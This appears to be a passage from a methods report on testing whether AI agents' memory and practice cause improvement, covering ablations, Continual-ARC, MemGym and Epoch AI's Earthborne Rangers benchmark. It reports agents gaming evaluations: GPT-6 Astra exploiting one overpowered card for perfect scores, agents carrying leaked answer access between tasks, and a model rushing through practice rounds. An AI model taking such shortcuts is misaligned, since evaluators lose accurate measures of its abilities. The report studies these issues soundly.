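Mesbahi and colleagues suggest a tuning period long enough to include some, but not all, of the changes an agent will face. In one of their environments, the rewards for certain objects switched back and forth ten times, and tuning on the first 20% let the designer see each version once. A stream of 40 tasks is usually too short to divide like this. If software generates the tasks, the designer can tune on separate streams with different hidden rules and keep the scored stream unseen until the settings are final.

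## Finding out whether memory caused the improvement

A positive gain shows that something the agent kept was useful. That could be its notes, the running conversation or a saved script. The notes may have hurt performance while the others more than made up for it. A developer who wants to improve the agent's memory needs to know which of these helped and which did harm.

Switching off one part at a time gives an incomplete answer, because two parts can hold the same knowledge. Here are made-up success rates for four versions of the furniture retailer's agent:

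| | Conversation cleared | Conversation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Notes cleared | 40% | 58% |
| Notes kept | 55% | 60% |

The notes add 15 points for an agent with no other memory, but only 2 points for one that still has the conversation, because the conversation also contains most of what is in the notes. A tester who only deleted the notes from the full agent would conclude that they are nearly useless, which would be wrong once the conversation grew too long to keep.

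### Five links between a lesson and a better result

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* compares stateful and reset agents, as the gain does, and adds four checks to find the cause of a disappointing result: whether the information is still stored, whether the agent can retrieve it, whether the agent uses it, and whether using it improves the result. It is also worth checking separately whether the agent wrote the lesson down in the first place and whether the lesson is still true.

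| Link | What to log | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Written | every change to the memory, and the task that prompted it | the agent works out the refund rule and saves only "refunds can be tricky" |
| Kept | a copy of the memory after each task | a later summary drops the $100 limit |
| Found | the exact text the model receives during each task | the rule is in the agent's folder but never enters the context |
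| Applied | what the agent does with the note, and with the note removed | the agent sees the rule and tries the refund tool anyway |
| Still correct | the true rule on the date of each task | the agent follows a limit that the retailer has since changed |

If each of the five links holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have held, the lesson helps on only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the tasks where it could. When an early link breaks, the tester has to repair it by hand before testing the next one. For example, if an agent never finds its notes, the tester can paste the relevant note into the context to see whether the agent follows it.

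### Where the chain broke in a stream of puzzles

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) gave agents 200 puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. There were 25 rules, and each came back seven times with a new grid, so agents could reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. Agents lost one point for each wrong answer or worked example, and 16 for each unsolved puzzle. After the 200 puzzles, they froze each agent's memory and gave the agent 100 new puzzles based on the same rules. The table shows how many fewer points each agent lost on these than an identical agent with its memory wiped.

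| What carried over | GLM-5.3 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's own notes | 25% | −1% |
| The same, with a request to save liberally | 26% | 2% |
| The same, with instructions to save a tested program for each rule | 74% | 3% |
| Worked examples, which software replayed automatically | 44% | 37% |
| Programs, which software stored and ran automatically | 81% | 65% |

The agents were told in their instructions that puzzles would recur with new grids, but both models still saved less with the harness's own notes than with a simple program that kept the worked examples and showed them again.

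GLM-5.3 Flash had written down a rule for every type of puzzle. Its harness, prime-agent, showed it six notes at a time and chose them before the puzzle was known, so the model saw the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle returned. Even if every rule it saw had cut the cost of its puzzle to zero, the agent could have saved only about a quarter of the total cost of the returning puzzles. Better note-taking would not have helped this agent much, because the harness usually failed to show it the right note.

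With GPT-6 Luna, memory failed at other steps. In prime-agent, a note lasts beyond the current session only if the agent marks it as global, and the agent never did. Asking it to save notes liberally fixed much of this, and the agent then cut its cost by 42%. The hermes-agent harness loaded its stored skills on every return, but they held general advice that didn't affect the cost. The openclaw harness never moved anything into its lasting memory. When the researchers told the agents to write a program for each rule, test it on the examples and reuse it, the cost fell by between 62% and 72% in all three harnesses.

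Those last figures are good evidence that memory caused the improvement, because the agents whose memory was wiped had the same instructions. The results for the harnesses as shipped are less certain. Some of prime-agent's built-in skills, including one called refine, failed to load in these runs, so the harness may do better when it works as intended. The puzzles are also unlike office work, and a model may be better at judging what to save in a field it knows.

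### Saving too much and losing what matters

An agent that saves everything can also fail to benefit from its memory. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will come next. In one of its experiments, several Claude models played Pokémon Red while keeping notes in files. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately. It had 413 files after 10,000 steps, spent much of its later effort searching them, and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept only strategies, plans and rules it had tested, in nine files, and won four badges. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, reports ten files for Fable 5.

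The comparison shows how differently the two models take notes, but it is weak evidence that short notes cause progress. Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have won more badges even without notes. To separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the model, a tester could give each model the other's files. If Fable 5 did badly with Sonnet 3.7's 413 files and Sonnet 3.7 did well with Fable 5's nine, the notes would explain the difference.

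Notes can also lose information after the agent has saved them. In another of Anthropic's tests, which Lorica describes, several agents updated one shared table of facts about contracts at the same time. They overwrote each other's work, leaving the table with 41 of the 57 facts it needed. When the agents instead kept a page for each contract and quoted its terms word for word, they captured all 57.

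Summarizing can change how certain a note sounds. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that played unfamiliar games and compressed 2,416 memory entries into 106. Early on, the agent guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves. It filed the guess under "confirmed mechanics" and then treated it as fact. A later version of the agent kept its rules as short programs, which it could run against the recorded history of the game. If a program predicted something that had not happened, the rule needed revision.

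A log of only the current notes would not show any of this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) recommends storing each item with its source, its date and a record of how it has been transformed. The paper also warns that a summary can drop the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and still score well on general recall tests.

### Checking whether the agent used a note

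The fourth link, applying the lesson, is the hardest to observe because an agent may mention a note in its reasoning and then do what it would have done anyway, or follow a note without mentioning it. The direct test is to copy the agent's state just before a decision, delete the note from one copy, run both copies several times, and compare what they do.

Comparing tasks on which a note happened to appear with tasks on which it didn't is much less reliable. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the *Continual-ARC* study, reports such a comparison for GPT-6 Luna in hermes-agent. The agent solved 52% of the 46 returns on which it received something that named the current puzzle, and 81% of the 129 on which it didn't. The notes may have misled it. But agents may also write more about puzzles they find hard, and they would do worse on those with or without the notes. A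 tester can settle this by withholding the relevant note on a random half of the returns.

*MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of comparison into a benchmark. It puts the memory in a separate module that decides what the model sees at each step, and attaches that module to existing tests of coding, customer service and web browsing. A tester can then replace the module without changing the model. The memory gain is the difference in score between a run with the module and the run without it. This still isn't a pure measure of memory because, as Xu and colleagues point out, an agent that remembers different things takes different actions and so encounters different problems.

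To find out whether a summary removed something the agent needed, the researchers return to the point where the harness wrote it, change what the model sees, and ask the model for its next action again. If the action changes, the missing text probably mattered. This costs far less than repeating whole tasks, because replaying only the steps where the harness shortens the history takes about a tenth as many model calls. One full coding attempt cost about $2.10, and the researchers estimate that comparing five memory methods with three full runs each would cost $6,300 across four of the test environments.

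In two of *MemGym*'s five parts, the researchers also made sure that the questions required memory. For the coding questions, they kept a bug only if at least two crucial facts could not be found by searching the repository again. For questions about research literature, they replaced names and numbers with invented ones. Before that change, leading models scored 0.70 to 0.85 from what they already knew. Afterwards, a model without memory scored close to zero.

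*MemGym* keeps a literature question only if a model does at least as well with selected notes as with the full text. This rule helps remove faulty questions, but it also favors notes, so better results with notes than with full text on these questions are little evidence that notes would help in other work. *MemGym* also mainly tests what an agent retains during one long task, so a high memory gain there does not show that the agent carries lessons to the next task.

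### Controls for other explanations

An improvement may have a simpler explanation than accumulated experience, even if the logs show that a note reached the agent and changed its behaviour. Researchers can test for this by changing the agent or its memory in several ways.

| Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| replace the memory with the full record of earlier tasks | Does the memory system add anything to the raw text? |
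| replace the notes with equally long notes from unrelated work | Would any extra text have helped? |
| replace the notes with a fixed reference document | Does experience add anything to a good handbook? |
| wipe the memory but allow the same total computation | Did the agent improve only because it had more time to think? |
| give the agent another agent's notes | Does the difficulty lie in writing notes or in using them? |
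| make some of the notes out of date | Does the agent check what it remembers? |

Memory systems often do worse than the first control. In the original Continual Learning Bench results, plain conversation history beat most of the dedicated memory systems. The replayed examples in *Continual-ARC* serve as a similar control.

A fixed set of instructions can produce much of the improvement that people credit to memory. When Lenton and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B their instructions and nothing else, it solved 22 to 33 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 13 to 26 without them. A tester who gave the instructions only to the agent with a memory would have counted that rise as learning. Lorica reports an Anthropic result in which more explicit instructions about using memory raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641, and that rise may also have come from the instructions themselves. To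 credit the memory, a tester would need the score with the same instructions and an empty memory, because advice like "test your assumptions" is useful even to an agent that has stored nothing.

The agents being compared should get equal computation, because memory systems use the model to write, sort and search notes. If an agent uses 20,000 tokens on a task and another 10,000 on its notes, the comparison agent should get 30,000 tokens for the task, or a second attempt. The total should also include the computation used for Anthropic's "dreaming", in which a model reviews past sessions between tasks.

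Extra time on a task can make up for some lack of experience. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, which gives agents a series of machine-learning problems, varied the time limit for GPT-5.6 Sol on one group of problems. As the limit rose from 15 minutes to 60, keeping earlier work improved the final score by less. But it improved the first solution by more, perhaps because longer earlier tasks had given the agent more to learn from.

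The same study tested whether the content of notes matters. Every task began in a new session, and the agent received summary cards from earlier tasks in the stream, cards from an unrelated stream, or no cards. Each card recorded a claim, the evidence for it, and when it might fail. Compared with unrelated cards, relevant ones improved the first solution for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.6 to 5.9 points on a 100-point scale, but all three then took longer to find good solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of card changed the final score by about the same amount from the no-card score. The study used only one short stream, so these differences could easily be chance. The unrelated cards also came from machine-learning work, so they may have contained general advice that helped with these tasks too.

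Giving one agent's notes to another makes it possible to test writing notes and using them separately. Lenton and colleagues had GLM-5.3 Flash work through the puzzles with their instructions. They then gave the 104 notes and files it produced to the weaker Qwen3.5-9B. The notes alone saved Qwen 1%, which is no measurable benefit, but the saving rose to 34% when Qwen also received the instructions. With the instructions and its own notes, Qwen had saved only 3%. Qwen therefore could not write useful notes and did not use good ones unless told how.

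### When memory is worse than no memory

A correct note can become outdated, and an agent that relies on it may then do worse than one that has to look the answer up. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a test that reversed the facts agents had stored. An agent with no memory scored 0.309, while an agent that only added to its memory and one whose newest entry overrode older ones both scored 0.210.

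How reliable notes need to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose a correct note raises the chance of success by b points and a wrong one lowers it by h. Notes help on average only if the share of them that are correct is greater than

h / (b + h)

If a correct note raises the score by 10 points and a wrong one lowers it by 30, more than 75% of the notes must be correct for memory to help overall. In practice, the harm from a wrong note is often larger than the benefit from a correct one, because a correct note only saves the agent a search, while a wrong one may lead it to skip the search that would have shown that the note was wrong.

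Regular rewriting is supposed to keep notes accurate, and sometimes it does. In Anthropic's Pokémon test, Claude had recorded the wrong location for a building and kept walking into the same trap. An offline review corrected the note by comparing it with the original log, and Claude then got past that part of the game.

That review could succeed because the log was still there. If a model rewrites its notes using only the previous version, errors and omissions can build up. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Lenton and colleagues, found on another stream of grid puzzles that a memory the model kept rewriting helped at first and then got worse. To detect this, a tester can save the memory after every rewrite and try each version on the same separate set of tasks. If version 5 scores 60%, version 50 scores 45% and an empty memory scores 50%, rewriting has turned a useful memory into a harmful one.

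Even accurate lessons can do harm if the agent applies them too widely. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* describes very specific cards that kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 working with a weaker type of model. It also includes a series of problems in which every equation but one has a symmetry that the agent can use to simplify it. The exception is designed to catch overuse of the trick, since an agent that applies it without checking will go wrong there.

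### A head start or a better search

The main Continual AutoResearch experiments help separate the effect of a better starting point from the effect of better searching. Five agents had 30 minutes per problem and either kept their whole session and files or started fresh. The search score is the agent's best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes and counted as zero until the first valid submission. The table shows the gain from keeping earlier work, in points out of 100.

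| Agent | First solution | Search | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents appear to search better with experience, but the measure also rewards submitting early. Suppose two agents submit the same solution, worth 80 points, and never improve it. If one submits after 3 minutes and the other after 12, their search scores are 72 and 48, even though the first agent searched no better than the second.

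Kimi K3's search gain seems to come mostly from reaching a valid solution sooner. It found its first one 9.2 minutes sooner when it kept its earlier work. At its typical final score of about 73, this adds roughly 73 × 9.2 / 30, or 22 points, which is about the same as its whole search gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also started sooner, but its first solutions were better too, and it was the only agent with a clear gain in its final score.

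When the researchers started timing at the first valid solution and subtracted that solution's score, the search gain became negative for every agent. This is evidence against the idea that experience improved the search, but it doesn't show that experience made it worse, because an agent that starts with a better solution has less room to improve. A fairer test would give a fresh agent the experienced agent's first solution and let both continue from there. If the experienced agent still finished ahead, it would have become better at searching.

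The smaller gains are also uncertain. The researchers repeated the comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose search gain averaged 6.1 points but varied by up to 7.1 points between repetitions. Each series had only three to five problems, which gave the agents little time to learn.

### One agent with zero gain for two reasons

On its first day, the furniture retailer's agent writes one note on the rule about return numbers for large refunds and another on which of two couriers will carry furniture upstairs. It then handles 20 large refunds and 20 upstairs deliveries, and halfway through the deliveries the couriers swap policies. Averaged over many runs, the agent completes 50% of each kind of task both with and without its notes, so its gain is zero on each.

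The tester first checks the logs. Both notes are still in the folder, unchanged. The harness adds the courier note to the context on every delivery, and the agent follows it. The harness never adds the refund note, because it picks notes that share words with the customer's message, and customers write about broken lamps, not return numbers.

Next, the tester splits the deliveries at the date of the policy change and repeats all the tasks with a correct, up-to-date note pasted into the context.

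| | Refunds | Deliveries before the change | Deliveries after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes cleared | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Notes kept | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Correct note pasted in | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Success on refunds stays at 50% when the agent is given an unrelated note of the same length, so the rise to 90% comes from the rule itself. The agent can use the rule but never otherwise receives it. On deliveries, the note raises success by 30 points while it is true and lowers it by 30 points once it is no longer true, so its average effect is zero.

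The two faults need different repairs. A better search would raise completed refunds to 90%, but later deliveries would stay at 20% because the agent already finds the courier note every time. Deleting notes after a week might return later deliveries to 50%, but it would also erase the refund rule. If the harness searched by meaning and the agent confirmed the courier's policy before each booking, the agent could complete 90% of the refunds and 80% of the deliveries, a gain of 35 points.

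## Testing a verdict of no learning, and ruling out shortcuts

An agent can also show no gain because the test was set up in a way that didn't bring out its ability to learn, a problem called under-elicitation. The opposite mistake is to credit an agent with learning when it has found a shortcut that raises its score without the skill the test is meant to measure. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a benchmark in which models replay an obscure board game and keep notes, has run into both problems. Its first results, in July 2026, showed no learning, but some newer models do improve.

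### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

In Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness using a deck of 24 cards chosen beforehand. The benchmark covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play those five days. The agent has to discover what its 21 objectives are. It gets the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards. The harness compacts the conversation several times per playthrough, so the agent can count on remembering only the details it writes down.

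In July, Epoch AI reported on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model had played up to 30 times and was told that only the last 20% of playthroughs counted. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives an experienced player had completed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher.

The models played badly in ways that practice should have fixed. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue, random play loses 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The published figures imply that normal play removes one more card each round, so 24 cards last an expert 15 rounds (24 / 1.6) but lasted these models about 8 (24 / 3.1). The models also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although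 the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through playthroughs 21 to 24 to reach the ones that counted. An agent that wastes its practice will have a flat curve even if it could have learned.

With only one to three runs per model, the test could also have missed a modest improvement. Suppose a model's score varies between playthroughs with a standard deviation of 2 objectives, and the model really improves by 2 objectives between the first six playthroughs and the last six. A single run would have only about a 40% chance of detecting this at the 5% level.

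To test whether better knowledge would help, Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice. They completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which Epoch AI considered modest for what was close to an answer key. It later wrote a more detailed guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, and the effect was larger. The effect in July was therefore small partly because of the first guide, rather than because the models couldn't follow advice.

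### Three revisions by September

Epoch AI changed the method three times in less than three months.

| | July 1 | July 27 | August 11 | September 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per model | 1 to 3 | at least 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Playthroughs per run | 10 or 30 | 10 or 18 | 10 or 18 | 10 |
| Final score | average of the last 20% | best of the last two | best of the last two | best of the last two |
| When the harness compacts | at 250,000 tokens | at about 90% of the context window | both settings tested, better result counts | at 250,000 tokens, or 90% of the window for Claude Fable |

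The most useful addition was a learning score, introduced in the July 27 version. It is the best score from the last two playthroughs of a long run minus the best score from a separate run of only two playthroughs, in which the agent knows it must score as high as possible right away. If an agent's best score is 11 after eight practice playthroughs and 8 without them, its learning score is 3. This is similar to subtracting a stateless run's score from a stateful run's, but the agent in the short run still keeps notes and can learn during its two playthroughs, so the learning score excludes anything it learns that quickly.

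A separate short run is a better baseline than the start of a long run. An agent may deliberately accept low scores in its early playthroughs while it experiments, which would make its later improvement look larger than it was.

Taking the better of two playthroughs rewards inconsistency. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. If practice raised an agent's standard deviation from 1 objective to 3 without changing its average, its learning score would therefore be about 1.1.

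The timing of compaction had large and opposite effects on different models. This table shows how much each final score changed when the harness compacted at 250,000 tokens instead of when the window was nearly full.

| Model | Change in score | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points | +0.1 |
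| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points | −2.5 |

Using the same setting for every model would therefore have put either GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 at a disadvantage of more than two objectives. The July 27 version delayed compaction for all models, which was the worse setting for GPT-5.5. But this doesn't explain the flat curves in the original report, which used 250,000 tokens, the better setting for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

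Counting each model's better score from two settings also inflates the scores slightly by chance. Epoch AI stopped doing this in September to save money, after finding that only the Fable models benefited from later compaction.

The models of the time still showed no evidence of learning in the larger samples. At the end of July, their learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero.

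### What the auditors wanted changed

Epoch AI hired the benchmark auditing company Generality Labs to review the original version. By Epoch AI's account, the auditors praised the game as "extremely well constructed" and found one software bug, which Epoch AI fixed in August. They were more critical of the game as a test of learning, concluding that it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting".

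| The auditors' suggestion | Epoch AI's response |
|---|---|
| run the agents without notes or without compaction | partly met by the learning score |
| make agents reorganize their notes regularly | declined, because keeping good notes is part of the ability being tested |
| allow many more playthroughs | declined, because 18 playthroughs cost much more than 10 and had little effect |
| warn agents before compaction, and compact between playthroughs | declined, because coping with compaction is also part of the ability |
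| use the same compaction method for every model | declined, because users will probably have each company's own method |

Epoch AI introduced the learning score four days before the date of the review, so it was not really a response to the audit. The score also doesn't isolate the effect of the notes. Epoch AI judged that turning off notes and compaction would make the game impractical, because a single playthrough is too long for the context window. A tester could instead let the agent play eight times, then delete its notes and clear its conversation before the two scored playthroughs. The agent could still write notes during each playthrough but could not carry over any from practice.

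Epoch AI accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most a model could learn, and says it wants to know how models perform "out of the box". That is a reasonable aim for someone choosing a product, but Epoch AI originally built the benchmark partly because a released model might learn something dangerous. Someone trying to make that happen wouldn't keep to the default settings. They could tell the agent to reorganize its notes, or write a better harness. The auditors' suggestions therefore matter more for assessing that risk than Epoch AI acknowledges in its replies.

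Scores on other tests of unfamiliar games also depend heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games that agents have to work out by playing. In October 2026, the news site EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard harness and 99.9% in another, called a Provider Adapter. A tester who used only the standard harness would have thought the model far less capable, although a harness can also raise a score by doing part of the task itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also counts the actions an agent takes to complete each level, as a measure of how much experience it needs, and Astra took fewer than people did.

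### Newer models that improve

By October 2026, the learning scores were no longer near zero. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained between 2 and 3. Epoch AI attributes the higher scores to better notes. The benchmark also changed over the summer, but the learning score compares long and short runs of the same model, so a change that affected both equally would cancel out.

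The smaller gains are less certain. If final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 objectives, the difference between the averages of five long runs and five short ones has a 95% interval of about ±2.9 objectives. A gain of 5 would be clearly above zero, but a gain of 2 or 3 in any one model could be chance. Gains across several models are stronger evidence. The figure for Opus 5.5 may also be somewhat high by chance, because it comes from one of several settings.

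In the later *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of the game. Opus 5.5 is not among them, which suggests that its gain of 5 objectives did not hold across settings. The July 2026 verdict was probably right about the models Epoch AI tested, at least with the simple harness it used, but it no longer describes the leading models.

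### Measuring how much people learn

The original report compared the models with one experienced player, who was recalling a recent game. Between July 15 and August 15, Epoch AI ran a proper comparison with 15 people from its researchers' personal and professional networks. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses of up to 50% for high scores. The players used a text interface similar to the agents' and had ten playthroughs, but only the last two counted. Epoch AI excluded two people who dropped out. The best of the remaining 13 completed all 21 objectives.

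Epoch AI calculates learning differently for people than for models. Nobody can wipe a person's memory and have them start again with only two playthroughs, so a person's learning score is the best of their final two playthroughs minus the best of their first two. This may overstate how much people learn, because they knew that their first attempts didn't count. Suppose a player's best score is 4 at the start and 12 at the end, but they could have scored 6 at the start had they tried for points immediately. Their learning score is 8, while the method used for models would have given 6. Epoch AI reviewed records of the games and saw nobody treating the early playthroughs as throwaways, so the overstatement may be small.

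Epoch AI could make the comparison fairer by calculating the models' scores as it does people's, from the first and last playthroughs of each long run, which would require no new data. It could also recruit a second group of people and give them only two playthroughs. Comparing the two groups would be close to the method used for models, whose learning score compares separate runs, though people differ from each other much more than runs of one model do.

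The choice of participants also affects the human result. Some already knew the game, which left them less to learn. If the two who dropped out were struggling, excluding them raised the average. Participants could also stop early if they announced beforehand that their next two playthroughs would count, and someone might do this just after they had started to play well. With 13 people, a few such cases could noticeably change the average.

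### A perfect score from one card

GPT-6 Astra did far better than any earlier model. It earned a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to an October 7, 2026 update summarized on Epoch AI's page of Benjamin Ou's publications. The card let Astra avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Earlier models had played the same card without using it to its full effect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called Astra's discovery "a creative way to break" the benchmark.

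Epoch AI banned the card in September, removing it from the game and from all the reference material. It also reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 without it. Tests on several strong models other than Astra had found no significant effect on their scores, so Epoch AI kept the older results.

There is a good case that finding the card was learning. Astra broke no rules, and the best human player had used the same card. An employee who notices that one form makes ten others unnecessary has learned something valuable about the job. The designers also banned the card only after a model had mastered it, which means they changed the test because an agent did well.

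However, Epoch AI wants to measure whether an agent improves at many connected skills, such as building a deck, limiting fatigue and planning a route. With the card, one line in the agent's notes could be worth more than improving at all of these skills. And once an agent reaches 21 objectives, its score can't show further learning.

Both arguments assume that Astra found the trick through practice. But the agents can look up cards before they play, so a strong model might recognize the card's power by reading it, which would be good reasoning rather than learning from experience. The two-playthrough runs can distinguish these explanations. If Astra does equally well in them with the card allowed, it didn't need the practice, and its learning score would be about zero despite its perfect games. If it exploits the card only in longer runs, experience helped it find the trick. Epoch AI plans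 to test new models with and without the card, which would allow the same comparison for them.

The ban makes it harder to compare models with people, because the human players finished more than a month before it and the best of them used the card. Models that play without the card are now compared with a human record set under easier rules.

Other shortcuts are clearly not learning. Froger and colleagues excluded from *No Reset* a pilot in which a configuration fault let agents carry access to the answers from one task to the next. Such an agent may do better on later tasks while an agent with its memory wiped may not, so even a comparison with a fresh start could show a gain. This shortcut differs from Astra's card, which would work for anyone who plays the game, because a real job has no answer file. Before crediting an agent with learning, a tester should read some of the attempts in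 which its score jumped and check whether the same trick would work outside the test.

### Twenty games with new rules

A tester can also look for shortcuts by changing the surface details of a task while keeping the rule the agent has to learn. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learn2Play Bench* with 20 text games they invented, many with rules that contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. Agents played the five hardest games ten times and the other 15 five times. The researchers aimed for three independent runs of each.

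The researchers measured learning gain as the average score in the last few plays minus the average in the first few, using three plays at each end for longer games and two for shorter ones. The table shows some of the results on a scale where 100 is roughly the best possible score. OpenCode is a general coding harness, while Claude Code and Codex come from the companies that make the models.

| Player | Best play | Average | Learning gain |
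|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, memory cleared after each play | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
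| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |

These gains are good evidence of learning, because Opus 5 did not improve when the researchers cleared its memory after each play. Its score fell by 5.1 points in that test, which gives some idea of how much chance can affect the result. GPT-5 Mini gained more than that, even though it is older and weaker than the models with flat curves in Earthborne Rangers, so the newest models can't be the whole reason the results differ. The invented games are much shorter, respond the same way to the same action in the same situation, and often depend on a few hidden rules, so an agent can more easily work out which choice caused a good or bad result.

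The results also support the auditors' concern about under-elicitation. Changing the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's learning gain by more than half and its best score by 17 points. Li and colleagues suggest that models do better in the harnesses they were trained with, but they did not test this.

The human record in the table combines the highest-scoring player in each game, out of 21 to 30 students, so it covers up to 20 different people, each chosen for having done well. The agents' figures average their runs without this selection. Despite this advantage, the human record has a lower learning gain than several agents, although its best score is higher. People seem to have explored more. The top three players in each game followed a worse attempt with a new personal best 33% of the time, while agents did so 22% of the time. The agents' apparent lack of exploration is similar to the narrow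 choice of decks in Earthborne Rangers.

An agent may also learn a rule without scoring higher. In a game about running a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were dangerous for which guests, but it gave away the safe rooms too early and left a later guest with nowhere to stay. It planned better on the next play. If the test had ended one play earlier, its score would have suggested that it had learned nothing. A tester should therefore ask an agent what it has learned before concluding from a flat score that it has not learned.

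Half the games kept their rules but changed characters, objects or layouts between plays. To see how much these changes mattered, Li and colleagues also ran versions in which everything stayed the same. They fitted a straight line to each agent's scores over ten plays and compared the slopes, in points per play.

| Agent | Same game each time | Changed game, same rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
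| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest of the nine agents tested when the game stayed the same, but came eighth when it changed. Some agents had learned which menu position to choose rather than why the item there was a good choice. Qwen 3.8 Max and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex improved slightly faster in the changing games, probably by chance, so the small drop for Opus 5 may also be due to chance. The drops of more than 2 points for Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash are less likely to be.

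EBR-bench has no equivalent check, because agents practise and are scored on the same five-day opening. Epoch AI could let them practise on the opening and then score them on later days of the campaign. An agent that had learned to limit fatigue should do well there, while one that had only memorized where to find the 21 objectives would have to start again.
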